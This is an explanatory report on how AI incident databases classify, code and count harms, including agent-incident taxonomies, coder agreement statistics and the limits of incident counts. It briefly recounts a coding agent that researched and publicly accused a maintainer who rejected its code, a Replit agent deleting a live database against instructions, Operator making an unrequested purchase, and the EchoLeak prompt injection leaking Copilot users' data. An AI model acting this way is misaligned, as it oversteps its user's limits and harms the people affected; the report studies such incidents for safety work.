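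Intent is hardest to assign when an AI system pursues an aim that nobody gave it. Wang and colleagues describe an autonomous coding agent that offered a change to a software project. The project's volunteer maintainer rejected the change because AI had written it. The agent then searched for information about him and published a post accusing him of discrimination.

Whoever ran the agent probably didn't intend the harm, since the task was to contribute code. But the agent gathered material about a particular person and used it against him in the post, which is different from an accidental error such as a mistranslation. "Intentional" would describe that behaviour better, though readers might think it means the agent had a human kind of motive. Coders could avoid the problem by recording what the user asked for, what the agent did, and whether the harm was part of the request.

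### What an analysis of an agent incident needs

An agent can take hundreds of steps between a user's request and the harm, and any of them may have contributed. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) adapts methods from fields such as aviation, where investigators trace an accident back through a chain of causes. It sorts the causes of agent incidents into three types.

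| Type of cause | What it includes | Example | Data that helps |
|---|---|---|---|
| System factors | Training data, learning methods, the developer's standing instructions, and the code that connects the model to its tools | A change to the standing instructions of xAI's Grok led it to bring up "white genocide" in unrelated conversations | Standing instructions, system documentation, logs of changes |
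| Contextual factors | The task, the tools, and the information available to the agent | A web page contains hidden instructions to the agent | User's request, pages and emails the agent read, tool versions and errors |
| Cognitive errors | Mistakes in observing, understanding, deciding or acting | A coding agent overlooks an existing part of the program and plans to build it again | The model's written reasoning, its responses and its actions |

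Ezell and colleagues use "cognitive errors" to mean flaws that investigators can observe in an agent's behaviour, without claiming that agents think like people. The model's written reasoning and actions can help with all three types, but the reasoning doesn't always accurately reflect how the model reached its decision.

Security researchers found a vulnerability in Microsoft 365 Copilot, called EchoLeak, that let an email with hidden instructions make the assistant reveal a user's confidential information. From public information, Ezell and colleagues could tell that Copilot's software had failed to filter out the instructions, but not whether the model had mistaken the instructions for the user's request or had recognised them as malicious and obeyed anyway. A developer would need to make the model better at recognising attacks in the first case, and make it more likely to refuse them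 in the second.

Public databases don't contain agents' activity logs, so Ezell and colleagues want developers to keep them and give them to investigators on request. This raises privacy problems because the logs can include everything a user typed and every document the agent opened. The proposal also conflicts with current practice. In 2025 Anthropic kept inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, which is too short for a harm that takes months to come to light. It kept them for up to two years when it detected a violation of its rules, and it had agreed with some customers to store nothing.

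Ezell and colleagues take an example from Paeth and colleagues in which two crashes involving the same self-driving vehicle have the same labels. The harm was similar in both, but one involved unexpected braking and the other a misidentified stop sign.

| Field | First crash | Second crash |
|---|---|---|
| Harm | Physical injury | Physical injury |
| Technical cause | Distribution shift (conditions unlike the training data) | Distribution shift |
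| Entity, intent and timing | AI, unintentional, after deployment | AI, unintentional, after deployment |
| Trigger | Unexpected braking | Misidentified stop sign |
| Cognitive error | Observation | Understanding |

Without the last two rows, the two crashes would look like the same kind of incident. An engineer might then collect more pictures of stop signs and leave the braking problem unfixed. More detailed harm labels wouldn't distinguish the crashes, because the harm was similar. A record needs to include the trigger, which a journalist may mention but most taxonomies have no field for.

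### A registry built for agents

In *The Agent Incident Registry*, Kumar, HN and colleagues (2026) tried to build such fields into a database from the start. Their registry has 487 records of agent-related events that became public between 2022 and September 2026. Each record needs a source and a word-for-word quotation that supports it. When the source doesn't establish a fact, the coder enters "unknown".

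| Field | Possible values |
|---|---|
| Causal role | The agent acted; the AI was the target; a person acted on the AI's output; someone only elicited a response |
| Route to disclosure | Observed attack or attempt; failure without an attacker; vulnerability reported to the company; research demonstration |
| Realised harm | Yes, if a real party suffered a consequence; otherwise no |
| Autonomy | Assistant; needs approval; semi-autonomous; fully autonomous |
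| Attack surface | Twelve parts or kinds of system, such as a coding agent or a memory store |
| Trigger | Eight families, such as hidden instructions, a malicious component, or autonomous action without an adversary |
| Guardrail | Any safeguards that the source mentions |

Kumar and colleagues use a field for realised harm to distinguish events that caused harm from demonstrated capabilities. They record realised harm for a July 2025 event in which a coding agent on the Replit platform reportedly deleted a company's live database, although its user had repeatedly told it not to make changes. They record EchoLeak as a demonstrated capability because nobody has documented harm to a customer, even though the paper they cite for it calls it a "real-world" exploit.

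A taxonomy can include fields for which there are no data. The sources for 390 of the 487 records don't mention whether the guardrails worked, and the agent's access to tools is unknown in all 487. These gaps support Ezell and colleagues' argument that public reports can't replace developers' own logs.

Even the causal role is often debatable. Kumar and colleagues flagged 113 records where people could reasonably disagree about it. Of the records where they judged that the agent had acted, 33 percent involved realised harm. Depending on how the flagged cases are resolved, that figure could be as low as 27 percent or as high as 42 percent. Publishing the flags lets readers calculate this range. Someone using the MIT causal taxonomy could let readers calculate a similar range by recording a second plausible entity wherever the choice is close.

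The registry's makers work for a company that sells security products for AI agents. They disclose this as a conflict of interest relevant to which events they collected and how they coded them. Others can check individual records using the source links and quotations, but can't tell from these which events the registry missed.

### Failures between people and agents

Wang and colleagues classify what happened between the agent and the people using or encountering it, which most schemes leave out. They searched 3,754 records from AIAAIC and the AIID for agents by product name, tag and title, and had 950 candidates after removing duplicates. They read the sources for each one and kept 695 in which a deployed agent had caused harm through its interaction with people.

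The search missed some relevant incidents. Wang and colleagues checked a random sample of 280 records outside the search results and found 23 that belonged in the collection. At that rate, about 230 of the 2,775 records outside the results would have qualified. All 23 fit the existing categories, which is some evidence that the categories are complete for these two databases.

One taxonomy sorts AI agent incidents into 12 failure modes and three stages, and an incident can have several failure modes. It also records how much autonomy the agent had. Autonomy is low if a person was involved in each of the agent's contributions, and high if the agent made decisions and acted on them itself.

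| Stage | Failure mode | Incidents | With high autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|
| During interaction | Unclear whether the user is dealing with an AI, or in what role | 88 | 25 |
| During interaction | Unclear where information comes from | 224 | 40 |
| During interaction | User can't see what the agent is doing | 38 | 19 |
| During interaction | User can't easily pause or limit the agent | 81 | 36 |
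| During interaction | Agent goes beyond the task | 261 | 91 |
| When something is wrong | Nobody notices the error in time | 152 | 38 |
| When something is wrong | No time to stop a visible error | 60 | 54 |
| When something is wrong | Attempt to stop the agent or hand over to a person fails | 42 | 17 |
| When something is wrong | No effective way to repair the damage | 42 | 20 |
| Over time | Behaviour drifts from the agent's role or the user's wishes | 56 | 13 |
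| Over time | Permissions extend beyond their original purpose | 44 | 28 |
| Over time | User becomes unhealthily dependent | 54 | 5 |

All 12 failure modes occurred at both levels of autonomy, but they took different forms. A student asked an image generator to make her portrait look more professional, and it lightened her skin and gave her blue eyes. A journalist asked OpenAI's Operator agent to find cheap eggs, and it bought a dozen with his card for about $31. Both systems went beyond the task, but the student could discard the picture, while the journalist had already paid. If the same agent had only had permission to search, it would have returned a list of prices.

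Wang and colleagues conclude that the way a company sets up an agent often shapes a failure more than the model does. If a taxonomy labels only the model's error, readers can't tell from the label that, for example, a confirmation step before a purchase would have prevented the harm. However, the high-autonomy incidents are mostly recent, so some of the differences between them and lower-autonomy incidents may reflect newer products or changes in what journalists report.

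One proposal is for databases to record the agent's level of autonomy, the number of actions since the last human input, whether a checkpoint existed, whether anyone could reverse the outcome, and who bore the harm. Its claim that neither AIAAIC nor the AIID records autonomy is accurate for the AIID's basic record. However, CSET's optional labels for the AIID include a field for autonomy with three levels: a human in the loop, a human who watches and can intervene, or no human at all. Not every AIID incident has this label.

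### Choosing between designs

Exclusive categories are easy to count because each incident has exactly one cause, so the shares add up to 100 percent. But Pittaras and McGregor's annotators found an average of 3.8 technical causes per incident, so keeping only one would discard about three-quarters of them. Sidhu and colleagues ask whether categories can be both exclusive and exhaustive without being too coarse to be useful. The MIT causal taxonomy achieves both by using "other" for whatever doesn't fit, but its categories are as coarse as Sidhu and colleagues fear.

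Kumar and colleagues match their records to a list of ten security risks for agents, allowing several risks per record and putting the dominant one first. The 451 records that fit the list have 964 labels between them. Readers can count only the dominant labels to get shares that add up to 100 percent, or use all the labels to find every case of a certain risk. Someone still has to decide which risk is dominant, but the record keeps the other risks even if that decision is doubtful.

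The second difficulty is that technology changes faster than databases do. Sidhu and colleagues point out that a taxonomy of methods written before the transformer, the design behind today's language models, would now put most incidents under "other". Categories of harm last longer, because a death or a financial loss is the same kind of harm whatever software was involved.

GMF stays current by letting annotators add new labels at any time, but this makes incidents from different years harder to compare. If annotators introduce a label for hidden instructions in 2026, its absence from a 2023 incident could mean either that the incident involved no hidden instructions or that the label didn't exist yet. A trend line for that label would rise even if the failures were equally common in both years.

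The AI Incident Database describes the MIT domain taxonomy as having 23 categories, while Sidhu and colleagues count 24 at the same level, probably because the database's description follows an earlier version. Older and newer incidents can still be compared after a category is added, but only if coders check whether the older ones belong in it.

Going back to label old incidents is feasible, since Pittaras and McGregor estimate that each one takes three to five minutes once the labels exist. At that rate, labelling the 1,505 AIID incidents that Wang and colleagues counted in June 2026 would take one person 75 to 125 hours. The annotators would need technical expertise and would have to repeat the work after each major revision, but that is a modest amount of work for a database that people use to study trends.

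Sidhu and colleagues think that several taxonomies can be useful side by side, because they help people answer different questions. For the weapons detector, CSET's labels describe the harm to the student, GMF's labels describe the likely weakness in the model, and Wang and colleagues' categories could describe the cancellation that failed to stop the response. Some schemes are more specialised, such as one for incidents that involve children. A single taxonomy for every purpose would make records easier to combine, but it would have to be very large or leave out what some users need.

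The advantage disappears if people apply the taxonomies to different incidents. Sidhu and colleagues note that no taxonomy in the AIID has been applied to the whole database. Suppose one team labels the harm in 200 of the 1,505 incidents, another labels the cause in 200, and both choose their incidents at random. On average, only about 27 incidents would have both labels, too few to find out which causes lead to which harms. If both teams labelled the same 200 incidents, the labelling would take the same amount of work and all 200 would have both labels.

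## How incidents are collected and coded, and how far coders agree

Before a researcher can count an incident, someone has to find it, decide whether it qualifies, check whether the database already contains it, and label it. A mistake at any of these steps changes the counts and may not be visible in the finished record.

### From a court filing to a database row

The law firm Sullivan & Cromwell filed an emergency bankruptcy motion that contained AI-generated errors. Atherton and McGregor use the case as an example in their guide for AIID editors, so readers can follow it from the first news story to the finished database row.

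According to the AI Incident Database, its first editors found stories by looking through the first three pages of Google results. Now anyone can submit a report through a form with fields for the source's web address, title, authors, dates and full text. The form can fetch the text automatically, but the submitter should check it against the original. Editors may remove advertisements and menus but must not reword the story, because it is the evidence for the record.

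An editor then checks that the event meets the AIID's definition of an incident and that at least one source supports the essential facts. The motion qualifies because it reached a court and burdened the people in the case. If a lawyer had caught the errors in a private draft, the editor would normally leave the event out.

The editor also searches for an existing record by the names of the firm, the case and the system, because later news of the same event, such as a judge's penalty, belongs with the first report.

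Next, the editor writes a title and a description of about 500 characters and chooses a date. If the editor can't establish when the event happened or when the harm began, the guide allows substitutes such as the date of a lawsuit or, as a last resort, of the article. The choice of date affects trends, because a discriminatory decision from 2023 that comes to light through a lawsuit in 2026 could appear under either year, depending on what the sources contain.

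The law firm goes in the "deployer" field. If the firm hasn't disclosed which AI tool it used, the editor shouldn't guess the developer from the firm's clients or from a product's popularity. This avoids false accusations, but a count of incidents by developer will leave out cases where the user didn't disclose the tool.

Editors may have to reclassify or remove an incident later, for example if a forensic report that identified a video as a deepfake turns out to be forged and nothing else supports the involvement of AI. Editors also merge duplicate names for the same company, which can raise that company's incident count without any new incident. They can't ordinarily undo a mistaken merge, so Atherton and McGregor tell them never to merge two names only because they look similar.

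### Three ways to collect incidents

The OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor (OECD AIM) gets its stories from Event Registry, a commercial service that follows news around the world and uses machine learning to group articles about the same event. AIAAIC is closer to the AIID because people choose and write its entries.

| Step | AIID | OECD AIM | AIAAIC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding events | Public submissions and editors' searches | Automatic news monitoring | Public submissions and editors' searches |
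| Deciding what to include | Editors | Language models | Editors |
| Joining reports of one event | Editors | Clustering software | Editors |
| Likely mistake | Missing an event that nobody submits | Splitting one event into two, or joining two similar events | Missing an event that nobody submits |

An editor can recognise that a court filing concerns last year's crash, but clustering software may miss the connection if the wording and dates differ. Software can process far more stories, though, while human-run collections depend on a small number of people. Paeth and colleagues thank 96 named submitters for the AIID's first 3,300 or so reports, and a CSET survey found only two active collections that rely on the public, journalists and watchdog groups for reports.

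### Matching a report to an incident

One of the AIID's earliest records concerns a robot that punctured a can of bear repellent in an Amazon warehouse. One headline said that 54 workers had received treatment, and another said that 24 had gone to hospital. A person can easily tell that both describe the same accident, and Russo, Orlando and colleagues (2025) tested whether software can do the same in *Automating AI Failure Tracking*.

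The researchers used 3,805 reports that editors had already assigned to 815 incidents. A language model turned each report's title and text into a list of numbers that represents their meaning, and did the same for each incident. The program then ranked the incidents by how closely their numbers resembled the report's. The researchers trained the models on 75 percent of the reports and tested them on 475 others.

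The best model put the correct incident among its top three suggestions for 98.2 percent of the reports, and the published ranking scores imply that it put the correct one first for about 95 percent. With titles alone, the top-three figure fell to 77.2 percent, and an older method that mainly matches shared words reached 58.4 percent.

Russo and colleagues also simulated a growing database by adding training reports in date order. Top-three accuracy rose from 92.1 percent with 571 reports to 95.3 percent with 2,855, although it dipped to 88.3 percent in between.

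These results are good evidence that software can help an editor find an existing record. They don't show that it can replace the editor, because every test report belonged to an incident already on the list, so the program never had to recognise a new one. If a second robot accident in another warehouse closely resembled the first, software that always suggests the nearest match would suggest the first accident's record. The test may also have been easier than real editing, since editors had written the incident descriptions after reading reports about the same events, possibly including some of the test reports.

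Researchers who combine databases also have to identify duplicate records, on a larger scale. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026) pools records from the AIID, AIAAIC and OECD AIM. It first joins records that share an AIID number or article URL, then groups similar ones and has a language model decide which describe the same incident. The model must keep records separate when in doubt, because wrongly merging two incidents would erase one of them, which is worse than leaving a duplicate.

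That rule suits someone looking for examples, who can ignore a duplicate but can't recover a lost case, but it is less suitable for counting. If the model leaves 50 duplicates and wrongly merges five incidents into others, the total will be 45 too high. Most of the surplus will probably be duplicates of famous events, because those have the most records to merge.

### What outsiders can't find out

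Paeth and colleagues drew on seven years of work on the AIID to describe four problems that editors keep facing. Unclear dates, repeated failures and harm to society as a whole make it hard to decide what counts as one incident. The fourth problem, missing information, often makes the others harder to solve.

For instance, the AIID has a single record for a US investigation into Tesla's Autopilot that followed more than a dozen fatal accidents. Paeth and colleagues explain that reports often group such accidents without the technical details that would distinguish them. Editors would therefore have little information to put in a separate record for each crash.

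Disinformation campaigns cause a similar difficulty. The AIID has a record for one deepfake of Olena Zelenska, the wife of Ukraine's president, and others for long-running Russian campaigns. Journalists often describe such a campaign as a whole and leave out the dates and targets of its parts. Editors may record both the campaign and an event within it, so anyone who counts the rows may count that event twice.

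Outsiders usually don't know which version of a model was running, what instructions and data it had, or how many people it affected. The company may know some of this, but other facts may be impossible to recover because the system kept inadequate logs or someone destroyed them. Nobody can observe what would have happened without the AI system. Paeth and colleagues therefore expect gaps even where the law requires companies to report.

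### The cost of coding by hand

CSET labelled harms in the AIID unusually carefully. According to the AI Incident Database's *CSETv1 Charts*, two annotators classified each incident independently, colleagues reviewed their work, and someone checked a random selection before publication. The annotators also answered simple preliminary questions, such as whether physical objects were involved. Paeth and colleagues report that these questions reduced the differences between annotators' answers but didn't remove them, partly because people bring their own culture and experience to the task.

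Between June 2022 and June 2024, CSET labelled nearly 300 incidents, or about 12 a month, and then stopped. At that pace, labelling the roughly 1,600 incidents now in the AIID would take more than ten years, not counting new ones. Because the labelling stopped in 2024, CSET's labels cover almost no harm from recent AI agents.

To account for this, the database's maintainers now prefer taxonomies whose owners intend to maintain them and keep applying them to new incidents (*RAIC AIID Taxonomy Policy*, 2025).

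### Measuring agreement with kappa and alpha

Cohen's kappa estimates chance agreement from how often each coder uses each category. Suppose two coders sort 100 incidents into "physical harm" and "other harm", agree on 80, and each put 70 under physical harm.

| | Coder B: physical | Coder B: other |
|---|---|---|
| **Coder A: physical** | 60 | 10 |
| **Coder A: other** | 10 | 20 |

If the coders had assigned their labels at random in those proportions, both would have chosen "physical" for 0.7 × 0.7 = 49 percent of the incidents and "other" for 0.3 × 0.3 = 9 percent. Chance agreement is therefore .58. Kappa is the agreement beyond chance, divided by the most that was possible:

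kappa = (.80 − .58) / (1 − .58) = .22 / .42 ≈ .52

The formula in Bean and colleagues' benchmark review would give a chance agreement of .50 and a kappa of .60, so a reader needs to know which version of kappa a study reports.

Kappa can be low even when coders agree often, if one category is rare. Suppose each coder puts 90 of the 100 incidents under physical harm, and they agree on 80, all of them physical. Chance agreement is .82, so kappa is (.80 − .82) / (1 − .82), or about −.11. This low value is fair for the rare category, since the coders never agreed on a case of it.

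Small samples make kappa estimates very uncertain. By a common approximation, the 95 percent confidence interval for the .52 above runs from about .34 to .71. With ten incidents instead of 100, it would be about three times as wide.

For ordered labels such as severity, researchers often use a weighted kappa. With quadratic weights, the penalty is the square of the distance between two ratings, so a disagreement between 1 and 4 counts nine times as much as one between 2 and 3.

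Krippendorff's alpha is based on disagreement:

alpha = 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance)

In the first example, the observed disagreement is .20. The two coders assigned 200 labels, 140 "physical" and 60 "other". The chance that two labels drawn from them differ is 2 × 140 × 60 / (200 × 199), or .422. Alpha is 1 − .20/.422, about .53, almost the same as kappa. Alpha's advantage is that it also works with more than two coders, missing labels and ordered categories.

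Researchers usually want an alpha of at least .80 and draw only tentative conclusions from values between .667 and .80. A widely used scale for kappa is more lenient, with values from .41 to .60 labeled "moderate". The agreement in the example would therefore count as moderate on the kappa scale but fall short of the standard for alpha.

### Labelling by language model

The MIT AI Incident Tracker uses a language model to label every incident in the AIID. *Scalable AI Incident Classification* (Mylius, 2025) describes the original design, which makes two separate requests to Anthropic's Claude Sonnet for each incident.

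1. The model reads all the reports, summarises the incident, lists the harms, and assigns the risk domain and the labels for cause.
2. The model receives only the structured list of harms and rates the severity of each type.

The second request leaves out the original reports' commentary because Mylius found that this commentary contributed to wrong ratings. An indignant article could presumably make a minor harm look serious. The drawback is that the second request can't correct errors from the first. If the model overlooks an injury when it lists the harms, it won't rate that injury later.

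The tool also stores a short justification for each decision and a rating of its confidence, so people can investigate mistakes. *Measuring AI harms with multidimensional Lorenz Zonoids* (2026) describes a later export with 30 severity ratings per incident. Each of ten types of harm has separate ratings for harm directly associated with the incident, secondary harm, and harm inferred from the available information. Adding these ratings together would mix reported harm with the model's inferences.

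In early spot checks, Mylius estimated that the severity rating, on a five-point scale, differed by one or two points from a human's in about 20 percent of incidents. A few ratings were much further off, in some cases because the reports were sparse or inconsistent. Errors were more common for qualitative harms than for those with measurable quantities.

The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) reports a later, more formal test. Two reviewers with backgrounds in AI research independently labelled ten incidents, using only the reports and the instructions given to the model. They then settled their disagreements, and the researchers compared eight models' labels with the agreed ones.

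Before that discussion, the reviewers' weighted kappa was only .31 for severity and .56 for EU AI Act risk level. For severity, risk domain and cause, several models' labels agreed with the final labels at least as well as the reviewers' labels had agreed with each other.

That comparison favours the models. Suppose each reviewer matches the final labels on 80 percent of incidents, and their mistakes are independent and never the same. They would then agree with each other on only 64 percent. A model that matched the final labels on 70 percent would beat this "human baseline" even though it made more mistakes than either reviewer.

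The models did worst on the EU risk level, where four of the eight had a negative kappa. They had trouble telling the legal definitions apart. The researchers asked one of the models, Claude Opus 4.6, to read the models' explanations and suggest clearer instructions. With five clarifications added, Opus 4.6 reached the human baseline on all five sets of labels.

But the researchers tested the new instructions on the same ten incidents they had used to write them, so the improvement may not carry over to others. With only ten incidents, each one also moves the agreement rate for a single label by ten percentage points. The MIT AI Risk Initiative plans a larger study with some incidents held back for testing. Its *AI Incident Tracker* page already describes agreement with experts as comparable to agreement between two experts, with an article forthcoming. The project's overview, *How is AI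 harming us?*, however, says no systematic validation study is complete.

A model can also label the same incident differently from one run to the next. When the researchers ran each model three times on the same incidents, Opus 4.6 was consistent 94 percent of the time and Haiku 4.5 only 69 percent. *The AI Model Risk Catalog* (2025) deals with this by classifying each AIID incident three times and keeping the labels that appear at least twice. This removes most of the errors that a model makes rarely, but few of those it makes often. If the runs are independent, a wrong label that the model gives 10 percent of the time is kept in about 3 percent of cases, and one that it gives 90 percent of the time is kept in about 97 percent.

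Using different models to code incidents helps if they make different mistakes. *Incident-Data Robustness Analysis of the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications (2026)* (2026) had three models vote on 6,639 incidents and recorded how far they agreed, so readers can set the ambiguous cases aside. It treats its counts for the 342 incidents from AIAAIC as less reliable than those for security incidents, because the AIAAIC entries read like journalism and many concern harms, such as discrimination, that fit poorly into a list of software vulnerabilities.

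### Which labels are least stable

Few studies of incident coding publish agreement figures. Mengesha and colleagues measured agreement on whether an incident fully matched a question about injuries involving autonomous vehicles. A study of AI incidents involving children reported coders' agreement, measured by alpha, on harm and failure mode.

| Label | Coders | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Severity of harm (MIT AI Risk Initiative) | Two people | Weighted kappa .31 |
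| EU risk level (MIT AI Risk Initiative) | Two people | Weighted kappa .56 |
| Match to a question about vehicle injuries (Mengesha and colleagues) | Pairs of people | Average kappa .56 |
| Match to a question about vehicle injuries (Mengesha and colleagues) | A model paired with people | Average kappa .69 |
| Type of harm to children | Human coders | Alpha .73 |
| Failure mode in incidents involving children | Human coders | Alpha .67 |

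The studies used different incidents and statistics, so small differences between rows mean little. Mengesha and colleagues had only three to six pairs of people per topic, too few to show that the model was as good as a human coder. In their test on chatbot incidents, one person agreed with the model perfectly, but Mengesha and colleagues don't rely on that result because labels may have leaked during the rating.

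Severity has the lowest figure, which is to be expected. A coder has to decide whether a harm occurred and then how bad it was, often from an article that gives no measure of either. The tracker's lowest level, "negligible", also includes incidents with no reported harm of that type. Most incidents probably involve only a few types of harm, so most ratings would be "negligible", and a few disagreements about the rest could lower kappa considerably.

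Labels for intangible harms are also unstable because, as Paeth and colleagues note, it can be hard to know whether such a harm happened or merely could have. If a hiring program ranks women lower but the employer ignores the ranking, one coder may record discrimination and another only a risk of it. To label failure modes and causes, coders often have to infer what went wrong inside a system they can't inspect.

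Clearer definitions can help with the hiring program, for instance by stating whether an ignored ranking counts. But they can't make up for an unpublished engineering log, so "unknown" is often the most accurate label for a cause. For severity, a researcher could replace the five levels with questions that coders can answer from the sources, such as whether anyone died or needed hospital treatment. This loses detail, but two coders reading the same article would be more likely to agree.

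## Why incident counts are not rates of harm

If the number of recorded AI incidents doubles in a year, AI systems may have become more dangerous, people may be using them more, or journalists may be paying more attention. A count of records combines all three:

recorded incidents = exposure × harm per exposure × probability of a record

Exposure is the number of occasions on which the harm could have occurred, such as miles driven or conversations held. Harm per exposure is how often the harm occurs per occasion, which is what most people mean when they ask whether a system is getting safer. The probability of a record is the share of harms recorded in the database. The equation is true by definition, as long as each harm counts once, but the three unknowns can't be worked out from the count alone.

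Suppose a database has 100 records about one kind of system in the first year and 200 in the second, while the number of times such systems are used grows from 1 million to 4 million. Records per million uses fall from 100 to 50. At least three different situations in the second year would produce those figures.

| | Uses | Harms per 1,000 uses | Harms | Share recorded | Records |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
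| First year | 1 million | 1 | 1,000 | 10% | 100 |
| Second year: safer system, same press attention | 4 million | 0.5 | 2,000 | 10% | 200 |
| Second year: same system, half the press attention | 4 million | 1 | 4,000 | 5% | 200 |
| Second year: much safer system, twice the press attention | 4 million | 0.25 | 1,000 | 20% | 200 |

Harm doubled in the first version of the second year, quadrupled in the second, and didn't change in the third, but someone who saw only the records would conclude in each case that it had doubled. Dividing the incident count by use corrects for exposure but not for press attention.

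Self-driving cars in the United States come close to the first version. The road safety regulator requires companies to report certain crashes, and Mengesha and colleagues counted 537 in 2024 and 1,021 in 2025. They estimated that the cars' mileage rose from about 57 million to 187 million miles, so reported crashes fell from about 9.4 to 5.4 per million miles. The true rate could have stayed the same only if the share of crashes that companies reported fell by about 42 percent in one year, which is unlikely when reporting is required by law. The mileage is less certain, because they extrapolated it from figures that the industry publishes irregularly.

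### The yearly counts in the AI Index

The AI Index, a yearly report from Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI), publishes incident counts from the AIID. *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2025* (Reuel, 2025) gives 233 incidents for 2024, up 56.4 percent from an implied 149 in 2023. *AI Index Report 2026* (Stanford HAI, 2026) gives 362 for 2025, up 55 percent from 2024.

AIID editors found at least this many events that had a public source and met the database's definition, and they are finding more each year. These figures don't show that AI systems cause harm more often per use. Reuel suggests that the rise in 2024 reflects wider use of AI and greater public awareness, and that people who know more about AI may report incidents more often.

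*The Watchtower Imperative* (Williams and Scurrell, 2026) takes the same three counts as a sign that companies are releasing AI faster than anyone can check its safety. That may be true, but the counts would also rise if every system became safer and use grew faster than safety improved. Nobody can settle this by dividing the 362 incidents by exposure, because the AIID covers car crashes, deepfake scams and chatbot conversations, which have no common measure of use.

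The counts also change after publication. Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2024* (2024) reported 123 incidents for 2023, but that total grew by about 21 percent in the following year as more reports arrived. If the 2024 total grew by the same proportion after its first publication, it would now be about 282, and the rise to 362 in 2025 would be 28 percent instead of 55 percent. But the 2025 total will probably grow too, so it is fairer to compare the counts at first publication, which were 123 for 2023, 233 for 2024 and 362 for 2025.

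Counts from older editions aren't comparable with this series. The 2023 edition used AIAAIC's figures, according to The Decoder's *Incidents of AI misuse are rapidly increasing* (2023). That edition also warned that older incidents may be underreported, because people had since become better at tracking incidents.

Stanford HAI notes that the OECD's monitor also shows a sharp increase. The monitor recorded 435 incidents in January 2026, while the AIID averaged about 30 a month in 2025. This agreement is weaker evidence than it seems because both collections depend on news stories, probably many of the same ones. A surge of press interest in AI would therefore raise both counts.

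### Which harms reach a news-based database

Mengesha and colleagues describe six filters that a harm has to pass before it appears in a public database. The examples here are invented.

| Filter | What has to happen | A harm that stops there |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | Somebody notices the harm | An applicant never learns that software ranked her last |
| Attribution | Somebody recognises it as an AI failure | A patient blames a doctor for a program's mistake |
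| Recording | Somebody makes a record, and it survives | A company deletes its logs after 30 days |
| Disclosure | The record reaches someone who reports it | The victim signs a confidential settlement |
| Capture | A submitter or program finds the report | Only a small newspaper in Lao covers the case |
| Scope | The report fits the database's definition | A study finds a biased pattern but no identifiable event |

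The effects of the six filters multiply. If half of the harms that reach each filter pass it, about 1.6 percent pass all six. If that share rises to 56 percent, about 3.1 percent pass all six, and the number of records almost doubles without any additional harm.

Sudden and dramatic harms are the most likely to be recorded as incidents, especially if they are new, obviously involve AI and happen to English speakers who can make themselves heard. For example, a fatal self-driving car crash is visible, a regulator investigates it, and newspapers report it. Cases of algorithmic bias are moderately likely to be recorded, since they may become public only through a lawsuit.

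Incident databases seldom record harms that are slow, spread thinly over many people, or invisible to those affected. Mengesha and colleagues give the example of a credit-scoring model in a non-English-speaking country that penalises residents of certain postcodes. No single applicant can afford to pursue the matter, no journalist reports it, and the lender eventually replaces the model without anyone identifying the pattern. Such a model could harm more people than all the year's robot accidents without being recorded as an incident.

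Richards and colleagues add that the AIID receives only a small fraction of the incidents reported in the media, almost all of them from English-language media. A few people also strongly influence its contents. Richards and colleagues found seven incidents involving police use of ShotSpotter, a system that locates gunfire by sound, but caution that this may partly reflect the interests of the small team of editors who submitted many of the reports. If one of those editors took up another subject, the ShotSpotter count could fall even if police use did not change.

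The preference for novelty can even cause recorded incidents to fall while harm rises. For example, news outlets may stop covering lawyers who file AI-invented court cases once hundreds have done it. For harms that have become very common, such as sexual deepfakes, Mengesha and colleagues recommend surveys and platform data instead of individual incident reports.

### Estimating harm and exposure separately

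Mengesha and colleagues propose a method that starts with a precise question instead of a count. The question has four parts, which they abbreviate as SORT. Their main example is about chatbots and self-harm.

| Part | What it specifies | In the chatbot study |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | Who or what is at risk | Conversations between US users and chatbots |
| Opportunity | What exposes the subject to the harm | The user seeks support about suicidal thoughts or self-harm |
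| Risk event | The harm to count | The chatbot encourages these, or fails to discourage them |
| Timeframe | The period | A calendar year, here 2024 and 2025 |

The analyst then estimates the total harm and the total exposure for each period. Mengesha and colleagues rank the possible evidence in four tiers:

1. **Direct measurement.** An authoritative source has the figure, as with the crash reports for self-driving cars.
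2. **Proxy measures.** No single source has it, so the analyst combines several partial ones.
3. **Expert judgment.** No public figures support even a rough estimate, so specialists give a plausible range.
4. **Abstention.** The experts can't agree, or the top of their range is more than 100 times the bottom, so the analyst gives no estimate.

Confidence in the result is only as high as confidence in the weaker of the two estimates. For self-driving cars, the crash data are tier 1 but the mileage data are tier 2, so overall confidence is medium.

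In the last step, the analyst compares the two periods and puts the question in one of four categories.

| | Exposure rising | Exposure falling |
|---|---|---|
| **Harm per exposure rising** | Escalating | Concentrating |
| **Harm per exposure falling** | Mitigating | Receding |

If the analyst can't establish one of the trends, the question is "unclassifiable". Mengesha and colleagues count this as a finding because it shows where data are missing.

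The labels describe only the direction of change. The self-driving cars are labelled "mitigating" although the number of crashes nearly doubled. Mengesha and colleagues say this category suggests that safeguards are working, but a rate can also fall because a system is being used in different conditions. If a company sends its cars into quiet suburbs, crashes per mile will drop even if the software stays the same.

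### Chatbots and self-harm

Mengesha and colleagues first used their AIID search to look for a lower limit on the harm in the databases. The search gave 2 harmful conversations for 2024 and between 10,014 and 110,025 for 2025.

Two composite records, which describe a pattern instead of a single event, account for nearly all of that increase. One is based on a statement by OpenAI about how many of its users show signs of suicidal thoughts, and the other on an assessment of chatbot characters that seemed designed to promote suicide and other harms. The first may not belong in a count of harm, because a user who shows signs of suicidal thoughts has been exposed to the risk of a bad reply but may have received a good one.

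The search tool's rule is to report no trend if either year has fewer than three full matches, and 2024 had only two. Mengesha and colleagues still note that the AIID figures point in the same direction as their main estimate, but this adds little support for that estimate.

The OECD's monitor had the opposite problem, with far more records than events. It had eight matches for 2024 and 77 for 2025. After Mengesha and colleagues removed duplicates and composite stories, one individual case remained for 2024 and three for 2025.

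The main estimate hardly uses the databases. Mengesha and colleagues built it from proxies in three steps.

1. **Users.** They combined ChatGPT's published user numbers with its share of web traffic and the share of its users who live in the United States. By their estimate, chatbots had about 34 million weekly US users in January 2024 and 243 million in December 2025.
2. **Exposure.** OpenAI reported in October 2025 that about 0.15 percent of its weekly users have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. Applied to every chatbot and every month, this gives about 4 million conversations in 2024 and 12 million in 2025.
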